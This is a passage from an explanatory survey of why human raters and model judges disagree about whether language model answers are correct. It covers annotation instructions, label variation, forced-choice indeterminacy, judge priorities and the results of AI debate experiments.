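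An experiment with a different story found no such problem. In *The importance of being earnest* (Cremers, Fricke and Onea, 2022), a character called Sue announces the result of a dice game after seeing only the first player's roll. Depending on that roll, the chance that she was right was 0%, 12.5%, 50%, 87.5% or 100%. The analysis covered 1,069 people, each of whom answered one of six questions about her statement. Only the actual result of the game affected verdicts on whether the statement was true, whether the answer was correct or whether Sue was right. Sue's evidence did affect whether people found her trustworthy or her statement natural. People mostly considered her justified only when she could be certain.

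Sue could have waited for the second roll, which may explain the difference. Participants may have been less willing to excuse her guess than Maria's reliance on what Tom had told her. In any case, the Maria stories do not show that people generally count a reasonable mistake as true.

It may also be hard to get raters to judge the evidence alone. The experiments in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* suggest that whether people consider an assertion justified depends heavily on whether it is true. A rater who knows that a model's answer was wrong may therefore judge the evidence for it too harshly.

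The same person can also apply different standards to different topics. In *The ambiguity of “true” in English, German, and Chinese* (Reuter, 2024), 79 English speakers read both the party story and one in which a student states the wrong chemical formula for sugar because her father told her it was right. Of these participants, 47% called the answer about the party true, but only 13% called the formula true. The gap was similar among German speakers (51% and 13%) and Mandarin speakers (72% and 30%).

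Reuter offers several possible reasons. Tom knows more about his own plans than a father is likely to know about chemistry, the student might lose exam marks over a wrong formula, and people may hold science to a stricter standard. The study did not test these separately, but it suggests that raters working through a mixed set of questions may become stricter when they reach the scientific ones, even if the instructions stay the same.

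### Whether people think a question has a right answer

Kölbel's account of faultless disagreement left open whether people who accept it for taste also accept it for morality. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, investigated this with small samples of students, nearly all at Princeton University. In the second of their three experiments, 76 people read 26 statements and said whether there could be a correct answer as to whether each was true. On average, 89% said yes for factual statements, 64% for social conventions, 53% for moral statements and 17% for matters of taste. Participants could hold an opinion about a statement and still deny that there was a correct answer. They generally agreed that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton, but only 17% thought this could have a correct answer.

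Responses to individual moral statements varied widely around the average. Most participants (83%) thought there could be a correct answer about whether robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong, but only 22% thought so about abortion and 17% about assisted death. Only nine participants gave the same response for all eight moral statements, so few participants had a single view about whether morality is objective.

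Goodwin and Darley also told participants that someone disagreed with them, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither was mistaken. They combined these responses with the earlier ones into a score from 1 (least objective) to 3 (most objective). Moral statements scored 2.60 on average, almost as high as factual statements at 2.70. This seems inconsistent with the gap between 53% and 89% on the first question. Part of the reason is probably that the researchers chose statements each participant felt strongly about, which would have favored statements about bank robbery over those about abortion.

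Later research confirms that the result depends on the method. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo, in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, note that judgments vary with the moral claim and with whether the people who disagree are similar to each other. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, found high rates of objectivism about harmful actions after they changed the design of their scenarios, partly by varying how well an alien party could understand the harm. Someone who declines to call a dissenter mistaken may therefore doubt that the dissenter understood the question, rather than believe that it has no right answer.

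*Moral Objectivism Across the Lifespan* (2016) found that younger people attributed less objectivity to moral statements than older people did, so results from students may not apply to raters of other ages. Studies are also hard to compare because researchers have used the same terms for different positions (Moss et al., 2025).

According to a summary by the philosopher Beebe, Goodwin and Darley reported in 2012 that people regard a moral statement as more objective when they think others agree with it. A rater asked to identify subjective questions may therefore say that a question has no right answer partly because they think it is controversial.

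### How instructions choose the standard

Whoever writes the rating instructions can decide how much to leave to the rater's judgment. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. Raters give their own views in descriptive annotation, as they would in a survey, and apply a set rule in prescriptive annotation, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs the descriptive approach, while a social media company enforcing its own policy needs the prescriptive one.

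To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All of them labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group had different instructions. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
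| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. Annotators who had it tended to disagree about the same posts as annotators who gave their personal views. This suggests that the group with the definition still relied on their own ideas of hate speech. A one-line definition of "correct" could fail in the same way, although the experiment did not involve answers from models.

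How to handle disagreement between raters depends on the approach. If raters are supposed to follow a rule, disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the organizers can look for the fault and fix it. Disagreement between raters who give their own views may reflect a real difference in beliefs or a mistake. Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving the choice of approach unstated, because the resulting labels neither capture people's beliefs properly nor reflect one rule applied consistently.

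Prescriptive annotation has its own drawbacks. Someone has to decide which view the guidelines will follow, and raters need time to learn and consult them. Guidelines also leave room for interpretation, as even long legal definitions of hate speech do. But when guidelines are written down, outsiders can at least see which view the labels reflect and can object to it.

Whether the abortion reply counts as correct depends on the instructions raters follow. If the instructions ask "Do you personally feel this answer is correct?", raters will probably split according to how far they suspect a political motive. If raters must pass any reply whose statements all follow from the study, the reply is correct. If they must fail any reply that omits a qualification likely to change the user's conclusion, it is incorrect. The last rule better suits a developer who wants to avoid misleading users, but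 raters would probably agree less often because they would have to guess what a user would conclude.

Raters can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied to each item, and proposes that they should. The developer could then distinguish a rater who failed the abortion reply for omitting "unsafe" from one who failed it because they thought the 13.2% figure was wrong.

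## Why raters disagree about the same answer

For a long time, people who built language datasets treated disagreement between raters as noise. They assumed every item had one true label and that a rater who missed it had been careless or badly instructed, so they took a majority vote or threw out items with low agreement. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that a single label makes sense when people largely agree, as they do about whether a photo contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. It makes less sense for much of language. Suppose a friend who is asked whether everything is OK replies, "I'm just mad at my agent." One rater may take this as a yes, because the problem is only the agent, and another may take it as a no.

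Plank avoids the word "disagreement" for such cases because it implies that the two views cannot both hold. Plank's paper introduced the term "human label variation", which it uses only for plausible differences, not slips of attention. Here the term covers any difference between raters' labels, since we can rarely tell from the labels alone which differences are slips.

By 2022 many researchers had begun to treat the variation as information. A model trained on every rater's label, rather than only the majority's, can learn which items are less clear-cut. Plank cites a 2019 study by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. It found plausible variation in at least 20% of the items. Throwing out such items wastes data, and there is some evidence that it can also make the trained model worse. Yet most papers that proposed ways to learn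 from variation still tested their models against a single label per item.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should preserve variation in raters' judgments for its own sake ("Selbstzweck" is German for an end in itself) during post-training, when they tune a model on human preferences. Preference datasets usually keep one label for each comparison, so if 70% of raters prefer a cautious answer and 30% a blunt one, the dataset records only the majority's preference. Someone who values variation for its own sake would object to this loss even if the model performed just as well without the minority's labels, because those labels record what some people want.

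### Why some disagreement is still error

The argument for preserving variation in raters' labels is convincing for preferences and values but much weaker for facts. For example, if a rater mistyped a sum, correcting the label does not remove anyone's point of view.

Having a judge rate the same answer twice can reveal some errors. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier) found that model judges scored the same texts inconsistently across repeated runs, and in the worst case almost arbitrarily. Differences in values or background cannot explain this, because the judge was the same each time. But inconsistency does not prove error, since a judge may alternate between 3 and 4 out of 5 because it finds both scores reasonable. Alternating between 1 and 5 is probably a sign of error.

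A rater can make the same error every time a question is repeated. For example, a rater who believes that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon will keep rejecting the correct answer. Checking the fact will expose this kind of error, even though repeating the question won't.

Plank recommends that researchers publish each rater's labels, background information about the raters, and details of how the labels were collected. In Plank's own projects, annotators were also asked to flag items they were unsure about and explain their choices. Plank still considers separating errors from real variation an open problem, partly because there is no agreed way to distinguish an error from a hard case.

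### From a rater's view to a single verdict

Some disagreement comes from the form that raters fill in. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) model this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, a preprint later published as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Their earlier framework for task indeterminacy dealt with which answers a model could validly give. The new one describes how a rater with a particular view comes to choose a particular option on the form.

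Take a model's statement that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, which raters must mark as correct ("Yes") or not ("No"). Other inventors had made electric lamps decades earlier, but Edison developed one of the first that were practical for homes. Some raters will therefore accept only Yes, some only No, and some will find either verdict reasonable. In the model, the verdict then comes about in three steps:

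1. Each rater has a stable response set, which contains every option they would consistently endorse if they worked carefully. Here the possible sets are {Yes}, {No} and {Yes, No}. The list θ* gives the share of raters who hold each set.
2. Raters sometimes lose concentration, so the set they would report can differ from their stable one. The error matrix E gives the probability of each reported set for each stable set.
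3. The form allows only one option. The forced-choice matrix F gives the probability that a rater picks each option, given the set they would report.

Together these steps produce O, the share of raters who pick each option:

O = F(E θ*)

Suppose that 20% of raters accept only Yes, 40% accept only No, and 40% accept both. If nobody makes a mistake, E changes nothing. Everyone who accepts only one option picks it, so the result depends on what the remaining 40% do. If q is the share of that group who pick Yes, then

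share picking Yes = 0.20 + 0.40 × q

Suppose 20% of raters think an answer is correct, 40% think it is incorrect, and 40% are unsure but have to pick Yes or No. If a quarter of the unsure raters pick Yes, 30% of all the verdicts are Yes. If three quarters do, 50% are, though nobody's view of the answer has changed. A small difference in instructions might be enough to cause this. Unsure raters would probably lean towards Yes if told to mark an answer as incorrect only when they are sure, and towards No if told to mark it as correct only when they are sure.

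Forced choice can also make raters look more divided than they are. When 30% of raters choose Yes, two raters drawn at random will give different verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). But their views conflict only if one accepts only Yes and the other accepts only No. If 20% of raters accept only Yes and 40% accept only No, this happens 16% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.4). In the other disagreements, at least one verdict is reasonable to both raters.

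In the same example, if a tenth of the raters who accept both options overlook Yes through inattention, the group that would report both shrinks from 40% to 36%, and the group that would report only No grows from 40% to 44%. Yes then gets 29% instead of 30% when q is a quarter, and 47% instead of 50% when q is three quarters. With these numbers, the form has a much larger effect than the lapses of attention.

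#### Why forced choices cannot reveal what raters accept

The calculation does not work in reverse. Even if nobody makes mistakes and researchers know that exactly a quarter of the raters who accept both will pick Yes, very different populations can produce the same result:

| Accept only Yes | Accept only No | Accept both | Pick Yes | Find Yes reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
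| 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 30% | 90% |

If researchers see only the 30%, the share of raters who find Yes reasonable could be anything from 30% to 100%. Hiring more raters would make the 30% more precise but would not narrow this range.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning it has a separate option for every possible set. A yes-or-no form is not fully specified because it has two options for three possible sets. Adding a "Maybe" option would solve the problem if raters were told to choose it whenever they found both verdicts reasonable. When raters compare two answers, the equivalent option is a tie. But raters have to use the extra option in the same way, and those who compared pairs of answers in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* often did not.

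Another solution is to let raters tick every option they find reasonable. In the Edison example, 60% would tick Yes and 80% would tick No. These add up to more than 100% because 40% would tick both.

#### What the model leaves out

In their model, Guerdan and colleagues assume that raters with the same stable set are equally likely to make a mistake, and that raters who would report the same set have the same chance of picking any given option. They acknowledge that real raters may not be so uniform. For example, a rater who distrusts the company behind a language model might choose "incorrect" whenever there is room for doubt. If one group has more such raters than another, the two groups' results could differ even though the same share of each group accepts each option.

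A stable response set contains whatever a careful rater would endorse, even if it is wrong. The rater who is wrong about the Great Wall has a stable set of {No} for a true statement. Under the model, this counts as a real difference in interpretation, because E covers only lapses. Removing all the noise the model describes would therefore leave shared misconceptions in the data, and researchers would have to check the facts separately.

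The framework also applies only to tasks with a fixed list of options, so it does not directly cover raters who score an answer's accuracy on a continuous scale.

### How forced choice affects the selection of model judges

Developers usually choose a model judge by having several candidates rate items that people have already rated, then picking the one that agrees most often with the majority label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests this method on 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The tasks included judging whether a text was toxic and whether a summary was fluent and consistent with its source.

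The researchers compared the selected judges on two tasks: deciding which of a model's outputs to block, and estimating what share of the outputs had some property. Judges selected by forced choice performed as much as 31% worse than those selected by response sets, though on some tasks both methods picked the same judge. In an example published with the software for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, which the standard method ranked fourth.

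The main reason is that models differ in how they choose when they find more than one option reasonable. In the preprint, Guerdan and colleagues asked eight judge models for both a forced choice and a response set. They then estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. A judge can therefore accept the same options as the human raters and still seem to disagree with them, because it chooses differently when forced to pick one. Another judge may match their forced choices while accepting quite different options.

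The Edison example shows how this affects a decision. Suppose a developer wants to publish a statement if at least half of the raters find "correct" a reasonable verdict. In the response sets 60% do, so the developer would publish it. But if only 30% picked Yes on the form, the majority label is No, and a judge that rejects the statement will score better than one that accepts it. A more cautious developer might block any statement that at least half of the raters could reasonably call incorrect. That rule blocks this statement, because 80% find No reasonable. Response sets don't determine which rule to use, but they show that the choice changes the decision, which can't be seen from the 30% alone.

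#### How far the experiments support response sets

The datasets in these experiments contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets. They assumed a probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis with different probabilities. In the Edison example, this probability is 43% when Yes gets 30% of the verdicts, and 20% when it gets 50%. The researchers took their range of probabilities from the model judges, and the values for people may fall outside it. The experiments therefore show how badly the standard method can fail under plausible assumptions, but they don't measure how badly it fails with actual raters.

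The comparison also favors response sets partly because the researchers used them to define good performance on both jobs. A forced choice may also contain information that a response set lacks. A rater who finds both verdicts on Edison reasonable may still think one is better, and ticking both boxes hides that preference. The researchers address a related worry, that raters might tick so many boxes that the results become uninformative, by arguing that forcing a single choice only hides the uncertainty. This argument is good when a rater has no preference between the options, but weaker when the rater has one. Asking raters for every reasonable verdict and then for the best one would capture both their uncertainty and their preference.

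Collecting response sets need not be very expensive. In the preprint, about 100 items rated both ways were enough to estimate how forced choices related to response sets for a task, and selecting judges with that estimate worked almost as well as using complete data. With only two or three options, ticking every acceptable option may even be easier than choosing one, though it probably takes longer when there are many options. Careless ticking affects the human ratings that all candidate judges are compared with, so it tends to leave their ranking unchanged, although it can still distort the estimate of how good each judge is.

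### Seeing the same qualities but weighing them differently

Two raters may disagree even when each has a clear favorite, so forced choice does not explain every split. They may notice different things in the answers or care about different things. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes. They use "perception" for how a judge compares two answers on individual qualities, such as clarity or detail, and "prioritization" for how much each quality counts towards the overall choice.

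In one pair of answers from the data, a user asks whether 1 + 1 is 11. Both answers give the sum as 2, but answer A treats 11 as a joke, while answer B explains how adding numbers differs from putting digits side by side. Of 21 model judges, 19 found A funnier and 18 found B more rigorous. The recorded human preference was for B, but someone could agree with the judges about both qualities and still prefer A.

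Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. Each of the 21 model judges picked the better answer in every pair and also compared the two answers on 87 qualities, one at a time. The judges made each of these comparisons twice, once with the answers in each order, which required 182.7 million calls to the models.

Judges who chose different winners still agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given quality, compared with 91.9% for judges who chose the same winner. These figures exclude two judges that were heavily influenced by the order of the answers. Including them lowers the 85.9% to 83.6%. In one pair of answers about home workouts, eight judges preferred one answer and 11 preferred the other, but all 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found answer A more insightful.

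These percentages probably overstate how much the judges agree, because a comparison counted only if each judge gave the same clear verdict with the answers in either order. That rule removes many of the closest cases. Even at 86% agreement, two judges who gave clear verdicts on all 87 qualities would disagree on about 12 of them for each pair of answers. A disagreement about one important quality could change which answer wins.

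#### Correctness is one of the hardest qualities to agree on

Agreement also varied widely around the average, depending on the quality. The table shows how often judges who had chosen different winners agreed about five influential qualities. Two judges picking at random would agree half the time.

| Quality compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 91.5% |
| Hallucination rate (how much the answer makes up) | 89.2% |
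| Quality of the strategy | 68.4% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% |

The judges mostly saw the same differences in harmfulness, but often disagreed about which answer was more accurate. Some of this gap may come from how the comparison works. A judge that cares a lot about accuracy will often pick the answer it considers more accurate, so two such judges will usually pick different winners only when they disagree about accuracy. A judge might also call an answer more accurate because it already prefers it. Neither explanation accounts for the high agreement about hallucination, which should be closely related to accuracy.

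Shared perception is a poor explanation for why raters disagree about whether an answer is correct. When two raters disagree about a fact, making them care more or less about accuracy will not show which of them is right.

#### Estimating what each judge cares about

To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's overall choices from its comparisons of individual qualities:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

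Each d records which answer has more of a quality, each w is the weight of that quality, and b accounts for a general tendency to choose A. For example, suppose only insight and specificity matter, b is zero, and each d is 1 if A has more of the quality and −1 if B does. If A is more insightful and B is more specific, a judge with a weight of 1 for insight and 0.5 for specificity gives A a score of 0.5, and so has a 62% chance of choosing it. A second judge who sees the same differences but has the weights swapped gives A a score of −0.5, and so has a 38% chance of choosing it and tends to choose B.

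Each judge's weights were very stable, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99 when the researchers fitted them separately on two halves of the data. But the correlation between different judges' weights averaged only 0.61, and 0.58 when the researchers fitted every judge's choices to the same set of comparisons, so priorities differed even when perception was held fixed. Gemma-4-31B, one of Google's open models, put more weight on following instructions than on correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B put more weight on empathy than on correctness.

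A more direct test used cases in which two judges gave clear verdicts on at least 20 of the same qualities and agreed about all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. They may have had different priorities, or they may have disagreed about qualities on which one of them gave no clear verdict. Some may also have found both answers equally good and had to pick one anyway, as in the model of forced choice. Such forced picks could explain the stable differences in weights only if the judges also had stable habits for breaking ties.

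The weights describe a judge's choices but not how it reaches them. The formula also gives each quality the same weight for every question from a source, but a sensible judge would presumably care more about empathy in a reply to someone grieving than in one about arithmetic.

#### Changing the weights

If judges already agree about many qualities, we may be able to change their verdicts without retraining them. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons fixed and used three quarters of the data to fit new weights to each source's reference labels. On the remaining quarter, average agreement with these labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. One benchmark accounted for much of this gain because clear differences in style made its labels easy to predict. Without it, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

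The researchers also compared reweighting with fine-tuning, which trains the judge itself on the labels. With 256 labels per source, reweighting did better for all four judges. With all the training labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four, possibly because it can change which qualities a judge detects as well as how much weight each one gets. Adding a rubric with the six most heavily weighted qualities also helped, but reweighting those same six did better for three judges and almost equally well for the fourth. A list of criteria doesn't specify how much each one counts, so people who write rubrics may need to say what should happen when criteria conflict.

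A judge can agree more with these labels without getting better at recognizing correct answers. The labels came from human preferences in nine of the sources, AI preferences in two, and a benchmark's own verdicts in six. The qualities associated with winning also differed between sources. For example, longer answers tended to win in Nectar, a collection labeled by AI, and to lose in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark. Weights that suit one of these two sources would therefore fit the other poorly, so someone has to decide which standard the judge should follow.

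#### Whether people show the same pattern

There is much less evidence about people. Cao and colleagues had seven raters judge 21 pairs of answers on which the model judges had disagreed, plus two control pairs. The raters chose a winner in each pair and compared the answers on two or three qualities, for 55 comparisons in total. On the 21 disputed pairs, two raters chose the same winner 57.6% of the time and agreed about individual qualities 92.8% of the time.

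When seven raters all pick a side, 52% of the possible pairs of raters agree in a 5–2 split and 71% agree in a 6–1 split. Overall agreement of 57.6% is therefore what we would expect if the typical vote fell between those two. Agreement on the qualities was 92.8%, about what we would expect if the raters were unanimous on three quarters of the comparisons and split 6–1 on the rest. The gap between the two figures is large, but there were so few cases that changing a single unanimous vote to a 4–3 split would have lowered average overall agreement by almost three percentage points.

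The choice of cases is a bigger problem than their number. The researchers picked pairs on which models disagreed, so the 57.6% is weak evidence of how often people disagree about ordinary answers. They also picked which qualities the raters compared. People will agree about which of two answers is longer or funnier if the difference is obvious, and different qualities could have produced a much lower figure than 92.8%. Seven raters are also too few to represent people with different beliefs, expertise or backgrounds.

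The human cases show that people can agree about what two answers are like and still prefer different ones, and Cao and colleagues conclude only that from them. Measuring how common this is would require randomly chosen answers and many more raters. The raters would also need to compare the answers on factual accuracy because, of the influential qualities in the table, it is the one on which model judges that chose different winners agreed least.

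## The judge's beliefs, knowledge and background

The rater who is wrong about the Great Wall rejects a correct answer because of a prior belief. A prior belief is what a rater already believed about the matter before reading the answer. Verdicts can also depend on how much raters know about the subject, and on their age, gender, ethnicity and country. In research on beliefs, raters mostly judge factual claims with known answers, while in research on background they mostly judge whether a text is offensive or unsafe. Findings about one kind of judgment may not hold for the other.

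### Prior beliefs

Raters can favor an answer because it agrees with what they or their party already believe. The effect of prior beliefs is easiest to measure on factual questions, where a belief can be plainly wrong. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on debate, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person decides which is right. The researchers who proposed debate in 2018 hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

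*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people had firm views. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68, half with mainstream scientific views and half skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. The researchers chose claims for which both answers would sound plausible, so a mainstream outlook did not give the answers away. For example, someone who trusts masks may not know whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

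Participants first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. In 448 sessions, they then questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides over three rounds. In another 448, they questioned a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for a randomly assigned side. The models could cite sources, but participants could not open them. At the end, participants judged the claim again.

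Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Mainstream participants and skeptics had similar accuracy before the debates (64.2% and 62.0%), and each group gained about seven percentage points from debate. With one adviser, mainstream participants fell from 63.4% to 56.0%, while skeptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. But the test of whether general outlook changed the effect of debate was inconclusive (p = 0.13), so this difference between the groups may be due to chance.

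A participant's first answer to the particular claim mattered much more than their outlook. The table shows what happened with a single adviser.

| Participant's first answer | Side the adviser argued | Sessions | Participant right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Participants switched sides in about 60% of the sessions in which the adviser disagreed with them. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but persuasion was more common. Participants who began with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when the adviser argued against it. Those who began with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, so participants had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

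An adviser that argues a random side is right half of the time, and a chatbot that tries to answer correctly will usually do better. Participants' final verdicts were right in 84% of the sessions with a correct adviser and 37% of those with an incorrect one. If they had responded the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, about 70% of their verdicts would have been right, the same as with debate. The experiment therefore shows that one-sided advice is risky when the adviser may well be wrong, but not that debate beats a reasonably reliable adviser.

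Another problem is that all the debates came after the single-adviser sessions, and only 51 of the 68 participants took part in the debates. The researchers chose those 51 partly for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. Before the debates, they were only slightly more accurate than the full group had been before meeting the adviser, but practiced and careful people may still learn more from an argument.

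#### A second experiment, with weaker beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) avoided this problem by giving each participant only one session. It analyzed 507 people across five experiments and used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as whether humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, such as whether the US in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or funded research into them and decided they were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft do not exist will tend to pick the second. Across the experiments, people's general and specific answers matched about two thirds of the time.

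Among the 92 people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy on the specific question rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The changes are hard to compare because the two groups started ten points apart. Their final accuracies differ by nine points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 24 points.

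A group that starts below 50% would also improve somewhat if its members guessed again. But guessing would have produced about three switches from wrong to right for every two from right to wrong, whereas in the debate group 19 people switched from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong. So debate probably helped these participants, even though the comparison with a single adviser is weak.

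The two studies agree more closely on how debate helps. The table divides participants by whether their first answer was right. For the COVID-19 study, it covers only mainstream participants.

| | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 87% | 43% |
| COVID-19, one adviser | 64% | 42% |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 89% | 35% |
| Unfamiliar science, one adviser | 56% | 41% |

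Debate was no better than a single adviser at correcting mistakes. It did better because people who were already right usually stayed right. With one adviser, someone who knows the answer may hear only the case against it, whereas in a debate they also hear the case for it. If this pattern holds more widely, debate will help most where people tend to start with the right answer but can be talked out of it, and less where a misconception is common.

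In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised the accuracy of people who began with a false general belief from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the wrong specific statement. Accuracy among those who began with a true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

#### What each design can show

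The COVID-19 study is better evidence about firm beliefs because it recruited people specifically because they held them. Its many sessions also made it possible to see what happened when an adviser agreed or disagreed with a participant. But practice and selection could explain part of the advantage of debate.

The later study has no practice effect, and its topics are closer to the cases debate is meant for, in which people must judge something they know little about. But it is weaker evidence about deep convictions, since few people care strongly about questions such as whether anyone has photographed a black hole. Its debate and single-adviser groups also differed in more than the number of models. They were in separate experiments with different average pay (£16.93 and £11.48 an hour), and the debate group read a finished transcript, while the single-adviser group questioned the adviser.

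Neither study assigned beliefs at random, which would be difficult and, for beliefs about vaccines, unethical. Skeptics may differ from other people in education or in how much they trust experts, so their beliefs about COVID-19 may not explain a difference between the groups.

#### Confidence, voting and discussion

In Carro and colleagues' study, a single adviser raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

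Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate. With one adviser, they worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so participants would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

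Combining several people's verdicts helped in a hypothetical vote. After collecting their data, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had read the same debates into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority verdict was right for 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. The members' own accuracy rose by 13 percentage points and the groups' by 19, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer most members favor. Giving more weight to confident members raised the groups' accuracy after the debate to 65.3%.

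In a separate experiment, group discussion did not make judges more accurate. The 127 participants read a debate and then talked it over for a few minutes in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading and was 62.2% after talking. Their average confidence rose from 56 to 71 over the session. When a person instead discussed the question with two models, one on each side, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. This evidence suggests that an organization using several raters would do better to collect their votes separately than to have them discuss the question.

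#### Models that imitate a rater's beliefs

Finding raters with particular beliefs is slow, so researchers have tried instructing models to hold those beliefs. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, COVID-19 views and other details of their human participants. After debates in which the debaters knew the profile, these model judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the people they imitated. However, they imitated those people poorly. After a debate, GPT-4o agreed with the corresponding person 66% of the time with a profile and 68% without one.

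Imitation failed in the other direction in Carro and colleagues' study. When they told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy on the specific questions fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while people who actually held such beliefs improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. The prompt told the model to answer from its assigned point of view but also to revise that view if the arguments were strong enough, and the model may have followed the first instruction more closely. In both studies, the models were a misleading guide to how people with those beliefs would respond to a debate.

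### Knowledge of the subject

A rater who cannot check an answer may look for signs that its author knows the subject. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, studied which signs people use. They had 100 people answer trivia questions on subjects such as basketball and classical music, and describe pictures related to those subjects. Another 160 people, the evaluators, read descriptions by two of the first group and guessed which one had scored higher on the trivia. The evaluators also took the trivia test.

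They correctly predicted the winner 65% of the time after reading one description from each person, and 74% after reading twelve. That is a good result, because even the scores on half of the trivia questions would have predicted the winner on the other half only 79% of the time.

Evaluators favored people who gave specific details, such as names. One person described a photograph as "Stephen King, the writer of Jurassic Park", which contains a true detail (the man is Stephen King) and a false one (Michael Crichton wrote *Jurassic Park*). To see how each kind of detail affected the choice, Bower and colleagues fitted this formula:

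probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + 0.32n − 0.36km))

Here n is how many more specific statements A made than B, whether true or false, and m is how many more false ones. The evaluator's own trivia score, from 0 to 1, is k, and w₀ allows for a general tendency to choose A. Each specific statement by A adds 0.32 to the sum in the brackets, and a false one also subtracts 0.36k.

Suppose an evaluator would otherwise be equally likely to choose A or B. One extra true detail from A raises the chance of choosing A to 58%. One extra false detail raises it to 53% if the evaluator scored 50% on the trivia, and leaves it at 50% if the evaluator scored 90%. So the less informed evaluators gave some credit for false details. Bower and colleagues describe the better informed as penalizing false details, but by these estimates even an evaluator who scored 90% gave no credit for them rather than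 a penalty.

Part of this result follows from the formula itself. It has no penalty for false details that applies to every evaluator, so under the formula an evaluator who scored zero must treat true and false details alike. Showing how much difference the evaluator's knowledge makes would require fitting the data with such a penalty. False details were also uncommon, at about 14% of all specific statements, which makes their effect harder to estimate.

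Counting details is a sensible way to judge people. People who scored above 90% on the trivia gave about three times as many specific details as those who scored below 50%, and most of the details were true. It probably works less well for judging a language model, which can give names and dates even on subjects it gets wrong. However, the evaluators saw only text written by people, and some raters may be more suspicious of a model than of a person.

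#### Experts and ordinary raters

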